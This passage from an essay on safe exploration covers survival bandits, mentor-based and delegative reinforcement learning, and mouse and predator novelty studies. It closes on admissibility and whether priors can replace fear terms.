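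The theorem doesn't cover Bayes-optimal agents, because they are not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The paper illustrates this with two levers. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until an unknown date and 1 on every step after that, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second lever already pays, so trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first lever. If the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the lever starts paying at step 150. The paper describes it as reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in this way, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

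The theorem shows that no agent can be sure of correcting all its mistaken fears without also testing the justified ones. Ruling out the world where the sixth jump leads to heaven would avoid the problem, but the agent would then be relying on a prior again. The theorem does not show that a Bayes-optimal agent is safe, since a prior that makes jumping look harmless will lead it to jump. It also does not bound when the destruction happens, which may be long after any horizon the agent's designer cares about.

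### Ruin before learning

The destruction theorem concerns the distant future, but in the survival bandit problem the damage comes early. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives an agent a small starting budget and several options with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. Each reward changes the budget, and the agent must stop for good when the budget reaches zero. One of the paper's examples is a medical trial that has to end if the patients do too badly.

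In an ordinary bandit problem, good algorithms have sublinear regret, which means their regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy achieves this in the survival problem. For every policy, there are reward distributions under which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

For example, suppose an agent starts with a budget of 1 and has two options, each of which either adds or subtracts 1. One option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it starts with option A and A is the bad one, it has a 90% chance of ruin in the first round. A policy that always used B would survive indefinitely with probability 8/9 and gain an average of 0.8 per round while it survived. The expected long-run gain of the agent that started with A is therefore at least 0.63 per round lower, however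 well it learns afterwards. Starting with B carries the same risk if B is the bad option.

Riou and colleagues look for policies that can't be improved in one world without doing worse in another. A Bayes-optimal agent makes a similar compromise, and its prior determines which worlds matter most. If the prior favours the wrong world, the agent may be ruined before it has any evidence.

A good policy in this problem often starts with a safer option even if another one pays more. Suppose one option wins one unit 10% of the time and loses one 1% of the time, while another wins one 60% of the time and loses one 30% of the time. Otherwise the budget stays the same. The first option gains only 0.09 per round on average, but an agent that starts with a budget of 1 and uses only that option has a 10% risk of ruin. The second gains 0.3 per round with a 50% risk of ruin. An agent that knows these odds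 should build up a reserve with the first option and then switch to the second, for a long-run average of about 0.27 per round, compared with 0.15 from using only the second. This careful start needs no danger term, since ruin has no penalty here except that the rewards end.

A danger term can still help an agent that plans imperfectly. In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) estimated each option's value by resampling its past rewards and simulating the rest of the game. They added an optimism bonus and subtracted a penalty λ for ruin. In their simulations, agents started with a budget of 0.5 and chose among eight options for up to 500 rounds.

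| Planner | Survived 500 rounds | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upper confidence bound | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Simulated futures, λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Simulated futures, λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| Simulated futures, λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Simulated futures, λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Simulated futures, λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

At λ = 0, the planner is designed to maximise the average final budget, yet it ended with a higher budget when a penalty for ruin was added. The penalty could not have raised a perfect planner's average budget. The λ = 0 version took too much risk to maximise that average, probably because it estimated the value of options from a handful of rewards and had an optimism bonus that encouraged exploration. The penalty compensated for those faults.

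### Exploring through a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous place without risking its life if the evidence comes from somebody else. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* compares this to childhood, when parents try to limit the danger so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

The paper's agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has a posterior over environments and another over the mentor's policy. On most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its beliefs. On the rest, the mentor chooses the action and Mentee observes the result. The more Mentee expects to learn by deferring to the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, the amount it can learn is limited, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The paper proves that Mentee's performance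 eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

The proof assumes that Mentee's prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. Safe exploration also requires a mentor who stays out of traps. Even then, only the exploration is safe, because when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and walk into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid. A square could contain a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 on three-quarters of visits, or a trap that gave −30 on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, posterior sampling and a third exploring agent. Those three tended to explore until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison didn't include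 a Bayesian agent without extra exploration, so we can't tell how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much from not exploring on its own.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a more precise guarantee for a smaller class of problems. It starts from a problem like Heaven or Hell, in which one action is good, another leads to a trap, and the agent can't tell which is which. Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate a step to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

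Kosoy's agent uses posterior sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor never enters traps, seeing it take an action is evidence that the action is safe. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which leaves a small risk of discarding the true one.

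If H is the effective horizon, the agent's total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to H^(1/4). With a horizon 10,000 times longer, the agent needs about ten times as many delegations, and the bound on its regret per step falls to a tenth. These results assume finitely many states, actions and possible worlds, with the true world among them.

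### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent in the real world may never see the same state twice, so it can't ask a mentor about every state. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent apply a mentor's answer to similar states. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs and can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

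They assume "local generalisation", which limits the harm from using an answer in the wrong place. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's choice there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. Following the advice for a nearly identical situation is therefore almost as safe as asking again.

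This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a rate that does not tend to zero or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can do better if it also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Then, as T grows, the fraction of rounds in which it asks and its total added risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor both tend to zero.

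An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe, so the next step was to include ordinary rewards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. The agent first works out its default action, then finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead, and if not, it asks. Its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both tend to zero.

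The number of questions may still be large. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions grows as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Up to constant factors, the agent would need to ask the mentor about 32,000 questions over a million steps when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10. The agent's performance is also measured against the mentor's, so the agent can pick up a mentor's unfounded fear of a place.

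These agents ask for a different reason from a Bayes-optimal one. If a Bayes-optimal agent could consult a reliable mentor by giving up one step's food, asking would be equivalent to a perfect inspection. But if the agent wrongly thought the risk was one in a thousand, it would enter without asking. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks because it has no record of a similar case, whatever it might guess about the danger. That rule requires more questions, but it gives some protection against the kind of mistaken prior that leads a Bayes-optimal agent into a lethal place.

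### Practising somewhere safer

An agent without a mentor may be able to learn about a dangerous place from a safe one that resembles it. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) uses the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. He could practise on a rope a few feet above the ground, because a step moves the walker the same way at either height.

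Their algorithm starts with an optimistic plan but follows it only after establishing that every step is safe. Until then, it explores safe actions analogous to the doubtful ones. For each pair of actions, the designer supplies a way to match their possible outcomes and a limit on how much the probabilities of matched outcomes can differ. For the two ropes, this limit is zero, so everything the agent learns on the low rope applies to the high one.

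Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action in its lifetime and acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. A lifetime guarantee is much stronger than a low risk at each step, because small risks accumulate.

The agent needs a lot of prior knowledge to achieve this. It must start with a set of actions known to be safe, and it must know all the rewards, including which actions do immediate harm. It still has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to trouble later. The proof also compares the agent only with policies that stay where a safe return to the starting area is possible. The agent can therefore avoid a rewarding area forever and still satisfy the guarantee if there is no safe way back from it.

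Other methods infer which places are safe by assuming that safety changes gradually from place to place. Roderick and colleagues describe several, including one by Turchetta and colleagues (2016). These methods use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. A rover that has measured a gentle slope can infer that the ground a metre away is probably gentle too, and it moves there only if even a pessimistic estimate is safe. Each new measurement extends the area it can enter. According to Roderick and colleagues, the methods of this type that they discuss assume that an action always has the same result in a given state. Most of them, including Turchetta and colleagues' method, also aim to explore as much as possible rather than earn reward.

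The belief that similar places carry similar risks is also part of a prior, and it can be wrong too. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays showing spots 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. Both probably carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, an agent that compared the spots only by width would treat the 3.1-millimetre spot as familiar and wouldn't ask for help.

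## Animals facing unfamiliar objects

An animal that meets an unfamiliar object usually has no mentor to ask and no harmless copy to practise on, so it has to rely on expectations it inherited or learned elsewhere and on what it can learn by looking. If animals explore Bayes-optimally, they should inspect the object before committing themselves and grow bolder as safe visits accumulate. They should also differ from one another in ways that different priors could explain. Mice fit this description quite well, but it is harder to show that they behave this way for the reasons the theory gives.

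### Mice and a new toy

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) put mice one at a time in a square arena 60 centimetres wide. Each mouse spent two days getting used to the empty arena. It then found a toy in one corner, either a plastic building block or a rubber dog toy, and could visit or ignore it for 25 minutes a day. The toy brought neither food nor harm. An overhead camera filmed the mouse, and software tracked its nose, ears and the base of its tail.

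At first, all 26 mice approached the toy, kept their noses closer to it than their tails throughout the visit, and then retreated. Akiti and colleagues call this a tail-behind approach and interpret it as risk assessment. Some mice later switched to tail-exposed approaches, in which the tail was at some point nearer the toy than the nose, while others never did. The time a mouse spent near the toy on the first day correlated strongly with the time it spent there on the second (0.87), but not with the time it had spent in the same corner before the toy arrived.

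In another test, nine mice had the toy in their home cages for half an hour a day, over four to seven days, before encountering it in the arena. They also started with tail-behind approaches but soon switched away from these, and they spent more time near the toy than nine mice that had never seen it. A Bayesian agent would do much the same, because safe contact at home would have lowered its estimate of the hazard, and finding the toy in an unexpected place would have restored some of its uncertainty.

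The researchers then measured dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for its role in learning about rewards. Some dopamine neurons project to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and respond to intense or novel stimuli but not to rewards. In 15 mice with a dopamine sensor, dopamine in this region rose as the mice reached their closest point to the toy and turned back. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the toy and took longer to expose their tails.

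Akiti and colleagues tested whether the dopamine affects behaviour by destroying these neurons in 17 mice and giving 17 others a sham operation. Mice without the neurons still began with tail-behind approaches, but afterwards they made more tail-exposed ones and spent more time near the toy. The dopamine therefore seems mainly to hold a mouse back after its first inspections. It may also contribute to inspection, because mice without the neurons made fewer cautious approaches and fewer of the cautious retreats that usually followed them. Software identified both movements by dividing the mice's behaviour into short recurring units.

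### A threat prediction that starts too high

Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a model-free learner, which doesn't represent predators or plan ahead. The mouse learns a threat prediction TP(t) for each moment t of a visit, and corrects it in proportion to the error

δ = threat(t) + γTP(t + 1) − TP(t)

Reward-learning algorithms use the same rule with reward in place of threat. The researchers first modeled the toy as a real threat. The predicted threat then only rises, so every simulated mouse ends up avoiding the toy, which real mice did not do. In their preferred version, the actual threat is always zero, but the predicted threat at the toy starts above zero. They suggest that this starting value depends on how conspicuous the object is and that dopamine in the tail of the striatum carries it.

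The mouse decides what to do just before it reaches the toy, and its prediction at that point starts at zero. The prediction rises over the first visits, as learning carries the toy's high starting value back to the decision point, then falls over later visits because nothing bad happens. The mouse compares the prediction with a fixed threshold, allowing for an uncertainty whose variance shrinks as 1/n over n visits. It engages with the toy when the prediction is clearly below the threshold, avoids it when the prediction is clearly above, and otherwise keeps inspecting. If the starting value is high enough, the prediction crosses the threshold while it is still rising. The mouse then stops visiting, so it never has the further safe visits that would lower the prediction.

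The threat prediction is a separate signal with its own threshold, so it counts as a danger term. Its starting value behaves rather like a prior, since enough experience removes it. But the prediction rises over a series of uneventful visits, which a Bayesian agent's estimate of a hazard can't do.

### The Bayes-adaptive mouse

Shen and Dayan (2025) fitted a Bayes-adaptive MDP to data from the same 26 mice. The simulated mouse moves between a nest (everywhere away from the toy), a cautious position at the toy (a tail-behind approach), a confident position at the toy (a tail-exposed approach), and a retreat. It plans as if a predator might detect it in either position at the toy, after which it would escape or die. Confident visits earn more reward, but a mouse detected during one is more likely to die.

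A visit lasts two, three or four steps. The hazard h_τ is the probability of detection on a visit of τ steps:

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

Each θ is an unknown probability with its own Beta prior, the same type of prior used earlier for the cave. The hazard rises during a visit, as it would if a predator were gradually noticing the mouse, and resets when the mouse goes home.

No predator ever appears, so each safe visit of τ steps adds one safe outcome to the counts for every θ up to θ_τ. Suppose a mouse's average estimates are 0.2 for θ₂ and 0.1 for both θ₃ and θ₄. Its estimated hazard is then 0.20 for a two-step visit, 0.28 for three steps and 0.35 for four. If its belief about θ₂ is equivalent to one detection and four safe outcomes, ten safe two-step visits lower the three-step hazard to 0.16 and the four-step hazard to 0.24, so short visits give the mouse grounds for longer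 ones. If its belief is equivalent to 20 detections and 80 safe outcomes, the average is the same, but the ten visits lower these hazards only to 0.26 and 0.34. Shen and Dayan call the first kind of prior flexible and the second inflexible.

The mouse approaches the toy because of a bonus, which comes from a pool G. The pool starts at G₀, shrinks by a fraction ω on each step at the toy and refills at a rate f:

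G(t + 1) = min{(1 − ω)G(t) + f, G₀}

With Shen and Dayan's settings, the first step at a full pool earns a bonus of 1.1 on a confident visit and about 0.98 on a cautious one, whatever the size of G₀. A larger pool takes longer to run down. Ignoring the value of what it might learn, the mouse prefers a confident visit once the extra bonus exceeds the product of the hazard, the extra chance of dying if detected, and the penalty for dying. Some mice reach that point as their estimate of the hazard falls.

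The mouse may also be risk-averse. Its plan satisfies

V\*(b, s) = maxₐ [ r(s) + γ min_ξ Σ ξ(s′) P(s′ | b, s, a) V\*(b′, s′) ]

where ξ changes the probability of each next state by a factor of at most 1/α, and the altered probabilities still add up to 1. This is a nested form of CVaR, which applies the distortion afresh at every step. With α = 0.5, a 20% chance of detection followed by a 10% chance of death becomes 40% followed by 20%, so the chance of dying goes from 2% to 8%. Ordinary CVaR at the same α would raise it to 4% at most. With α = 1 the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation for hyper-states.

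The planner searches five steps ahead, enough to cover the longest visit. For each mouse, Shen and Dayan simulated many parameter settings, kept those that most closely reproduced its behaviour, and then tried more settings near those.

| | Brave (12 mice) | Intermediate (5 mice) | Timid (9 mice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cautious, then confident and frequent, then confident but less frequent | Cautious, then confident with no later decline | Cautious throughout, less frequent later |
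| Average prior hazard of a two-step visit | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Prior hazard of longer visits | Rises slowly | Low for three steps, higher for four | Rises steeply |
| Flexibility of prior | High | Mostly high | Low |
| Fitted α | Higher | In between | Lower |

The three groups start with similar estimates for a short visit, so all the simulated mice begin cautiously. They differ in what they expect from longer visits and in how readily they revise their estimates. A timid mouse makes only two-step visits, so it learns nothing directly about θ₃ or θ₄. Its bonus pool runs down before its estimate of the hazard has fallen far, so it stays in the nest longer between visits. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

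Shen and Dayan therefore explain timidity differently from Akiti and colleagues. In the model-free account, a timid mouse stays away because its threat prediction has grown. In the Bayesian account, it stays away even though its estimate of the hazard has fallen slightly, because the toy's attraction has fallen further. The accounts also differ in what they predict for a longer experiment. A model-free mouse that has begun to avoid the toy learns nothing more, whereas a Bayesian mouse returns from time to time as its pool refills. Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, though this could take a very long time. The experiment ended too soon to test these predictions.

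### Pessimism or risk aversion?

Shen and Dayan found that they could fit the full range of behaviour equally well with a risk-neutral objective (α = 1) by varying the hazard priors. They could not fit it by giving all the mice the same hazard prior and varying α. Some mice went from two-step cautious visits to three-step confident ones, while others went straight to four steps. Reproducing the three-step confident visits requires a prior in which the fourth step is especially dangerous. Lowering α delays the switch to confident visits and eventually prevents it, but it doesn't shorten those visits from four steps to three.

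The first result weakly supports the claim that Bayesian agents can be cautious without a danger term. Shen and Dayan fitted the full model's nine parameters per mouse, six of them for the hazard prior, to only four or five summary statistics per mouse, such as the length of visits and the time of the switch. With that many parameters, the model could fit well even if mice don't reason this way. The failure of CVaR alone is more informative because the explanation concerns the shape of the hazard, not just the number of parameters. Shen and Dayan report both results without showing the fits.

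When both the prior and α could vary, the fits couldn't separate their effects. A timid mouse could have a pessimistic prior and little risk aversion, or a more optimistic prior and more risk aversion. This makes it hard to interpret the results for mice that already knew their toy. Their fitted hazard priors were lower and more certain than those of brave mice with a new toy, as one would expect, but their fitted α was also higher. A few days with a toy shouldn't change α if it measures a lasting trait. Shen and Dayan call the difference in α surprising and say they can't tell whether it is real.

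A reviewer for the journal *eLife* pointed out that a pessimistic prior and risk aversion should, in principle, be distinguishable over time, because safe visits make the prior less pessimistic but don't change risk aversion. Shen and Dayan replied that it is hard to convince an animal that its surroundings will never change, so an experimenter would probably have to test each mouse in a series of environments.

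Another reviewer doubted that such a simple experiment could show that mice do probabilistic calculations. Shen and Dayan accepted that a mouse might instead follow a ready-made policy, from earlier experience or evolution, that produces the same behaviour. They also didn't compare their model with a rival. They knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration, and the model-free account doesn't cover the length and frequency of visits. *eLife*'s editors judged the results convincing given the study's assumptions.

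Two of those assumptions matter especially here, and the first concerns the bonus. A fully Bayesian mouse would have beliefs about what the toy might offer and would calculate the value of investigating it. Shen and Dayan used the pool instead because that calculation would have been too demanding. The simulated mouse does account for what it will learn about the hazard when it plans, but it approaches mainly because of an optimism bonus of the kind discussed earlier.

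The second is a penalty for dying, which Shen and Dayan set by hand and did not vary. A planner that searches only five steps ahead needs a penalty like this to represent the loss of the rest of the mouse's life. Any amount beyond that loss would be a danger term, but the model doesn't estimate the value of the mouse's future, so we can't tell whether the penalty exceeds it. The "risk-neutral" fit therefore rules out a need for CVaR but not for an extra penalty on death.

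Neither study varied whether a bad outcome could be undone. A mouse version of the two-bush test would need two unfamiliar objects, one with signs of a predator and the other with signs that the worst outcome is a wasted trip.

The dopamine results leave a similar question open. Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum might set either a mouse's initial estimate of danger (the hazard prior) or how heavily it weighs harm. Removing the neurons would make the mouse bolder in both cases. They also describe an earlier experiment with air puffs, in which mice without these neurons retreated at first, as normal mice did, but did not go on to avoid the water spouts where they had received puffs, as normal mice did. This looks more like a failure to learn from harm, or to care about it, than a low initial estimate of danger.

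### How predators sample unfamiliar prey

A bird that finds an unfamiliar insect doesn't know whether it is good to eat, but it can find out by attacking a few. In work dating from 2011, Thomas Sherratt treated this as an optimal sampling problem. His Fields Institute talk abstract, *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, argues that bandit models can explain why predators attack more of an unfamiliar, unpalatable prey before rejecting it when that prey is common than when it is rare.

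The Gittins index explains why a bird should give up sooner on a rare kind of insect than on a common one. Suppose a palatable insect is worth 1 to the bird and an unpalatable one is worth −0.5. The bird doesn't know what fraction of this kind is palatable and considers every fraction equally likely. It should keep attacking while the index for the chance of a palatable insect is above one third. If the bird meets these insects rarely, so that the discount factor γ from one meeting to the next is 0.9, published tables of the index imply that it should give up after three unpalatable ones in a row. If the insects are about ten times as common, γ is about 0.99 and the bird should give up after six, because what it learns will be useful more often.

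According to the same abstract, bandit models also explain why unpalatable species tend to evolve a similar appearance. If two species look alike, predators apply what they learn from one to both, so each species loses fewer members while predators learn. *Diversity in Müllerian mimicry* (Aubier and Sherratt, 2015) uses the optimal sampling strategy to explain why such prey can still vary in appearance, both within one place and between regions.

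These predictions depend on the bird surviving its mistakes. If a single bad insect killed it, extra sampling would no longer be justified, as with the lethal option earlier. Most unpalatable prey only taste bad or make a predator ill, so the sampling models mainly apply to reversible harm.

### How long to wait before approaching

An animal can also learn about a possible predator by waiting to see whether it attacks. *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object* (Sherratt, Dewan and Skelhorn, 2023) presents a Bayesian model of this. The longer an observer goes without being attacked, the less likely it thinks the object is dangerous, until the expected benefit of approaching exceeds the expected harm.

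A simple version shows how the waiting time arises. If the object is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous object attacks at an average rate a, then after a quiet time t the probability of danger has fallen to

p e^(−at) / (p e^(−at) + 1 − p)

Suppose a is 0.1 per second and the animal approaches once the probability p falls below one in six. It waits about 2 seconds if p starts at 0.2 and about 16 seconds if p starts at 0.5. Waiting is an inspection that takes time, and the animal does it without a fear signal or a special drive to hesitate.

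Sherratt and colleagues fitted their model to published data on chicks attacking artificial caterpillars, some of which had eyespots, a snake-like defensive posture or both. The data file for *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object* covers four types of caterpillar, each with a pastry bait, and nine chicks for each type. Each chick was tested with only one type, in four trials over two days, and the experimenters recorded how many seconds it took to attack.

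The model separates how much danger a chick expects from how sure it is. The expected danger determines how long the chick waits, while the chick's certainty also affects how fast the wait shortens over repeated trials. Sherratt and colleagues use this distinction to explain why animals get used to weak warning signals faster than to strong ones. Shen and Dayan's flexible and inflexible mice differ in the same way.

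Field evidence suggests that caution depends on the local level of danger. In the studies that Shen and Dayan review, fish from waters with many predators inspect a predator more often than fish from safer waters, but from further away. Ground squirrels that live alongside the predator used in a test also keep further from it than squirrels that don't. More frequent inspection from a safer distance fits an agent that thinks danger more likely and can still learn by looking, but it fits equally well with a reflex that natural selection has tuned to the local predators.

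Hesitation can be optimal even when the animal has nothing to learn. Suppose a food pellet has a value of 1 to the animal, an attack has a value of −10, and the chance that the pellet is still there falls by about 10% a second. If the risk of an attack is 3% whenever the animal goes, it should go at once, because waiting only risks losing the pellet. But predators often gather where food appears. If the risk is 30% at first and then falls by about 40% a second, going at once has an average value of −2, and the animal does best to wait nearly 7 seconds. An animal that knew these odds would hesitate whether or not it was anxious, though psychologists call this kind of hesitation behavioural inhibition and often treat it as a sign of anxiety. If the animal still waited in a laboratory where the risk was constant, it might be applying an expectation that is usually correct outside the laboratory.

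### Mice and learning agents in the same maze

Standard reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, start without any of these expectations. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight mice with agents in a hexagonal arena full of obstacles. Thirsty mice had to cross the arena to reach water while a robot hunted them and gave them a puff of air if it caught them. In a simulated copy, an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. The main agent used TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its world and plans a few steps ahead.

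The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%. The mice visited 77% of the arena, mostly kept close to walls, and often paused near the entrance before setting out. The agent visited 21% of the arena, took direct routes and never paused. The mice changed their behaviour immediately after a single puff, whereas the agent usually needed several. Han and colleagues conclude that such agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and readily risk "death" for slightly faster routes.

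"Death" here is a penalty of 1, the same size as the reward for success, so the agent, unlike the poisoned caterpillar, had no future to lose. But its rewards may not fully explain its recklessness. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, the agent gained little by finishing about seven steps sooner than the mice. If every failure counts as a puff, the mice's record is worth about 0.67 per run and the agent's about 0.58. If the mice's routes were as safe in the simulation as in the arena, a risk-neutral agent should have preferred them. Perhaps it didn't because its input included the robot's position only while the robot was in view, with no record of earlier sightings. If the agent couldn't keep track of where the hidden robot might be, it would have gained little by stopping to look.

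Han and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changes the store of past experience the agent learns from. Events with negative rewards make up half of every training batch, and the method amplifies them by a factor of 200. With this change, the agent took more varied routes and followed walls more, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

The second remedy changes the value that the agent learns to predict. The new target is

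r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Varₐ Q(s′, a)]

where Q is the estimated value of an action, π(s′) is the action the agent would take in the next state, and the last term is the variance of Q across possible actions there. In this formula α sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with CVaR. Han and colleagues had noticed that the variance rose sharply when the predator appeared or came closer. They had also tried a general penalty for surprise, which did not make the agent wait.

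| | Mice | Standard agent | Agent with amplified bad events and variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the area mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The variance penalty is a danger term because it lowers the value of a state without changing what the agent believes will happen there. However, it measures how much the choice of action matters, which is not the same as danger. If half the actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the variance is 0.25. If every action leads to capture, the variance and the penalty are both zero. A state also gets a penalty if one action is much better than the others.

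The altered memory acts partly like a pessimistic prior. When the same move only sometimes leads to capture, showing the agent more of the captures makes it overestimate the chance of capture. But safe experience gradually corrects a prior, and it can't correct a training batch in which half the events are always bad. If the factor of 200 multiplies the negative reward itself, it is simply a much larger penalty. Like the learned fear penalty described earlier, neither the extra captures nor the factor of 200 protects the agent on its first encounter.

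Han and colleagues describe the combined method as a proof of concept. Training was unstable, and careful behaviour appeared only with particular settings. They took runs from two agents with different penalty strengths, which may have increased the overlap with the mice. The overlap measures only which places an agent visited, not how often. None of the agents planned with a prior over where a predator might be hiding, so the comparison doesn't show whether such an agent would have waited at the entrance without either remedy.

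## Can a prior replace an innate fear term?

Han and colleagues made a simulated agent behave more like a mouse by changing its memory and its learning target. If the third claim is right, they could have given it a suitable prior instead. The argument assumes that a fear-driven policy is worth keeping only if no other policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. Any policy that passes this test is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so an agent with that prior would behave the same way without a fear term.

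### From a policy to a prior

Statisticians call a policy that passes this test admissible. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald showed that in many problems every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. We can check this for the new option that is worth 120 if good and kills the agent if bad. The agent can enter at once, stay with its known food, or first spend a step on a perfectly reliable inspection.

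| Policy | Return if the option is good | Return if it is lethal | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 120 | 0 | below 0.012 |
| Look once, then decide | 118.8 | 99 | 0.012 to 0.949 |
| Stay away | 100 | 100 | above 0.949 |
| Look twice, then decide | 117.6 | 98 | never |

A very fearful agent might look twice. The second look reveals nothing new, so in both worlds looking twice earns less than looking once, and no prior makes it the best policy. Each of the other policies is best for some range of p.

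*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the theorem geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its returns in the two worlds. The agent can also reach any point between policies by choosing between them at random, so the achievable returns form a convex region. Admissible policies lie on its outer edge. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it that touches the region without crossing it, and the line's slope gives the prior odds of the two worlds.

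With infinitely many possible worlds, the result needs extra conditions. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) presents a version in which the set of worlds must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the losses must meet certain continuity conditions. Every admissible rule is then Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) states that without compactness, the Bayes-optimal rules generally don't include every admissible rule, which led Wald to introduce a broader definition of Bayes optimality.

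The theorem doesn't require the matching prior to be sensible. Entering at once is also admissible, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how contrived a prior can be. Admissibility can also be a very weak test. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policymaker choosing a treatment from data that can't identify its effect. Every decision rule is then admissible. If the data do identify the effect, only rules that compare the evidence with a fixed cutoff are admissible. An agent that stays out of a cave faces a similar problem, because what it sees elsewhere may give it no information about the cave.

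### Different beliefs behind the same choice

Even if a prior matches an agent's choices, the agent may not hold that prior. Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and other economists have studied this identification problem for decades. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed. She believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If it were worth three times as much, she would bet on his recovery as though the chance were 25%, since 0.1 × 3 is a quarter of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.

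A penalty for death can hide an agent's beliefs in the same way. Let S be the value of staying, G the value of the new option if it is good, and K a penalty for dying on top of the lost future. The agent enters when

(1 − p)(G − S) > p(S + K)

The penalty therefore has the same effect as multiplying the odds that the option is lethal by 1 + K/S. With S = 100, K = 500 and p = 0.05, the agent makes the same choice as an agent with no penalty and p = 0.24. Both agents enter only if G is above about 132.

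However, the prior that matches the penalty depends on what the agent already has. An agent without the penalty needs p = 0.73 if staying is worth 10, but only p = 0.07 if staying is worth 1,000. A prior can therefore replace a death penalty only as long as S stays the same. This limits an early view, mentioned by Tsakas, that economists needn't separate beliefs from values because either description predicts the same choices.

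Tsakas proposes a way to recover the true belief. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so her bets on which he took reveal her beliefs without distortion. If she puts the chance that he took the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56% if he doesn't, Bayes' rule implies that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. An experimenter could use this method with people, but it would be hard to use with mice because the conditional bets have to be explained.

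### What exposure and a change of stakes reveal

An experimenter can also learn something by changing an animal's circumstances. Suppose three agents each have a known food worth 100 in total, with γ = 0.99. The experimenter offers each agent one meal in a dangerous-looking place, after which the agent would return to the known food.

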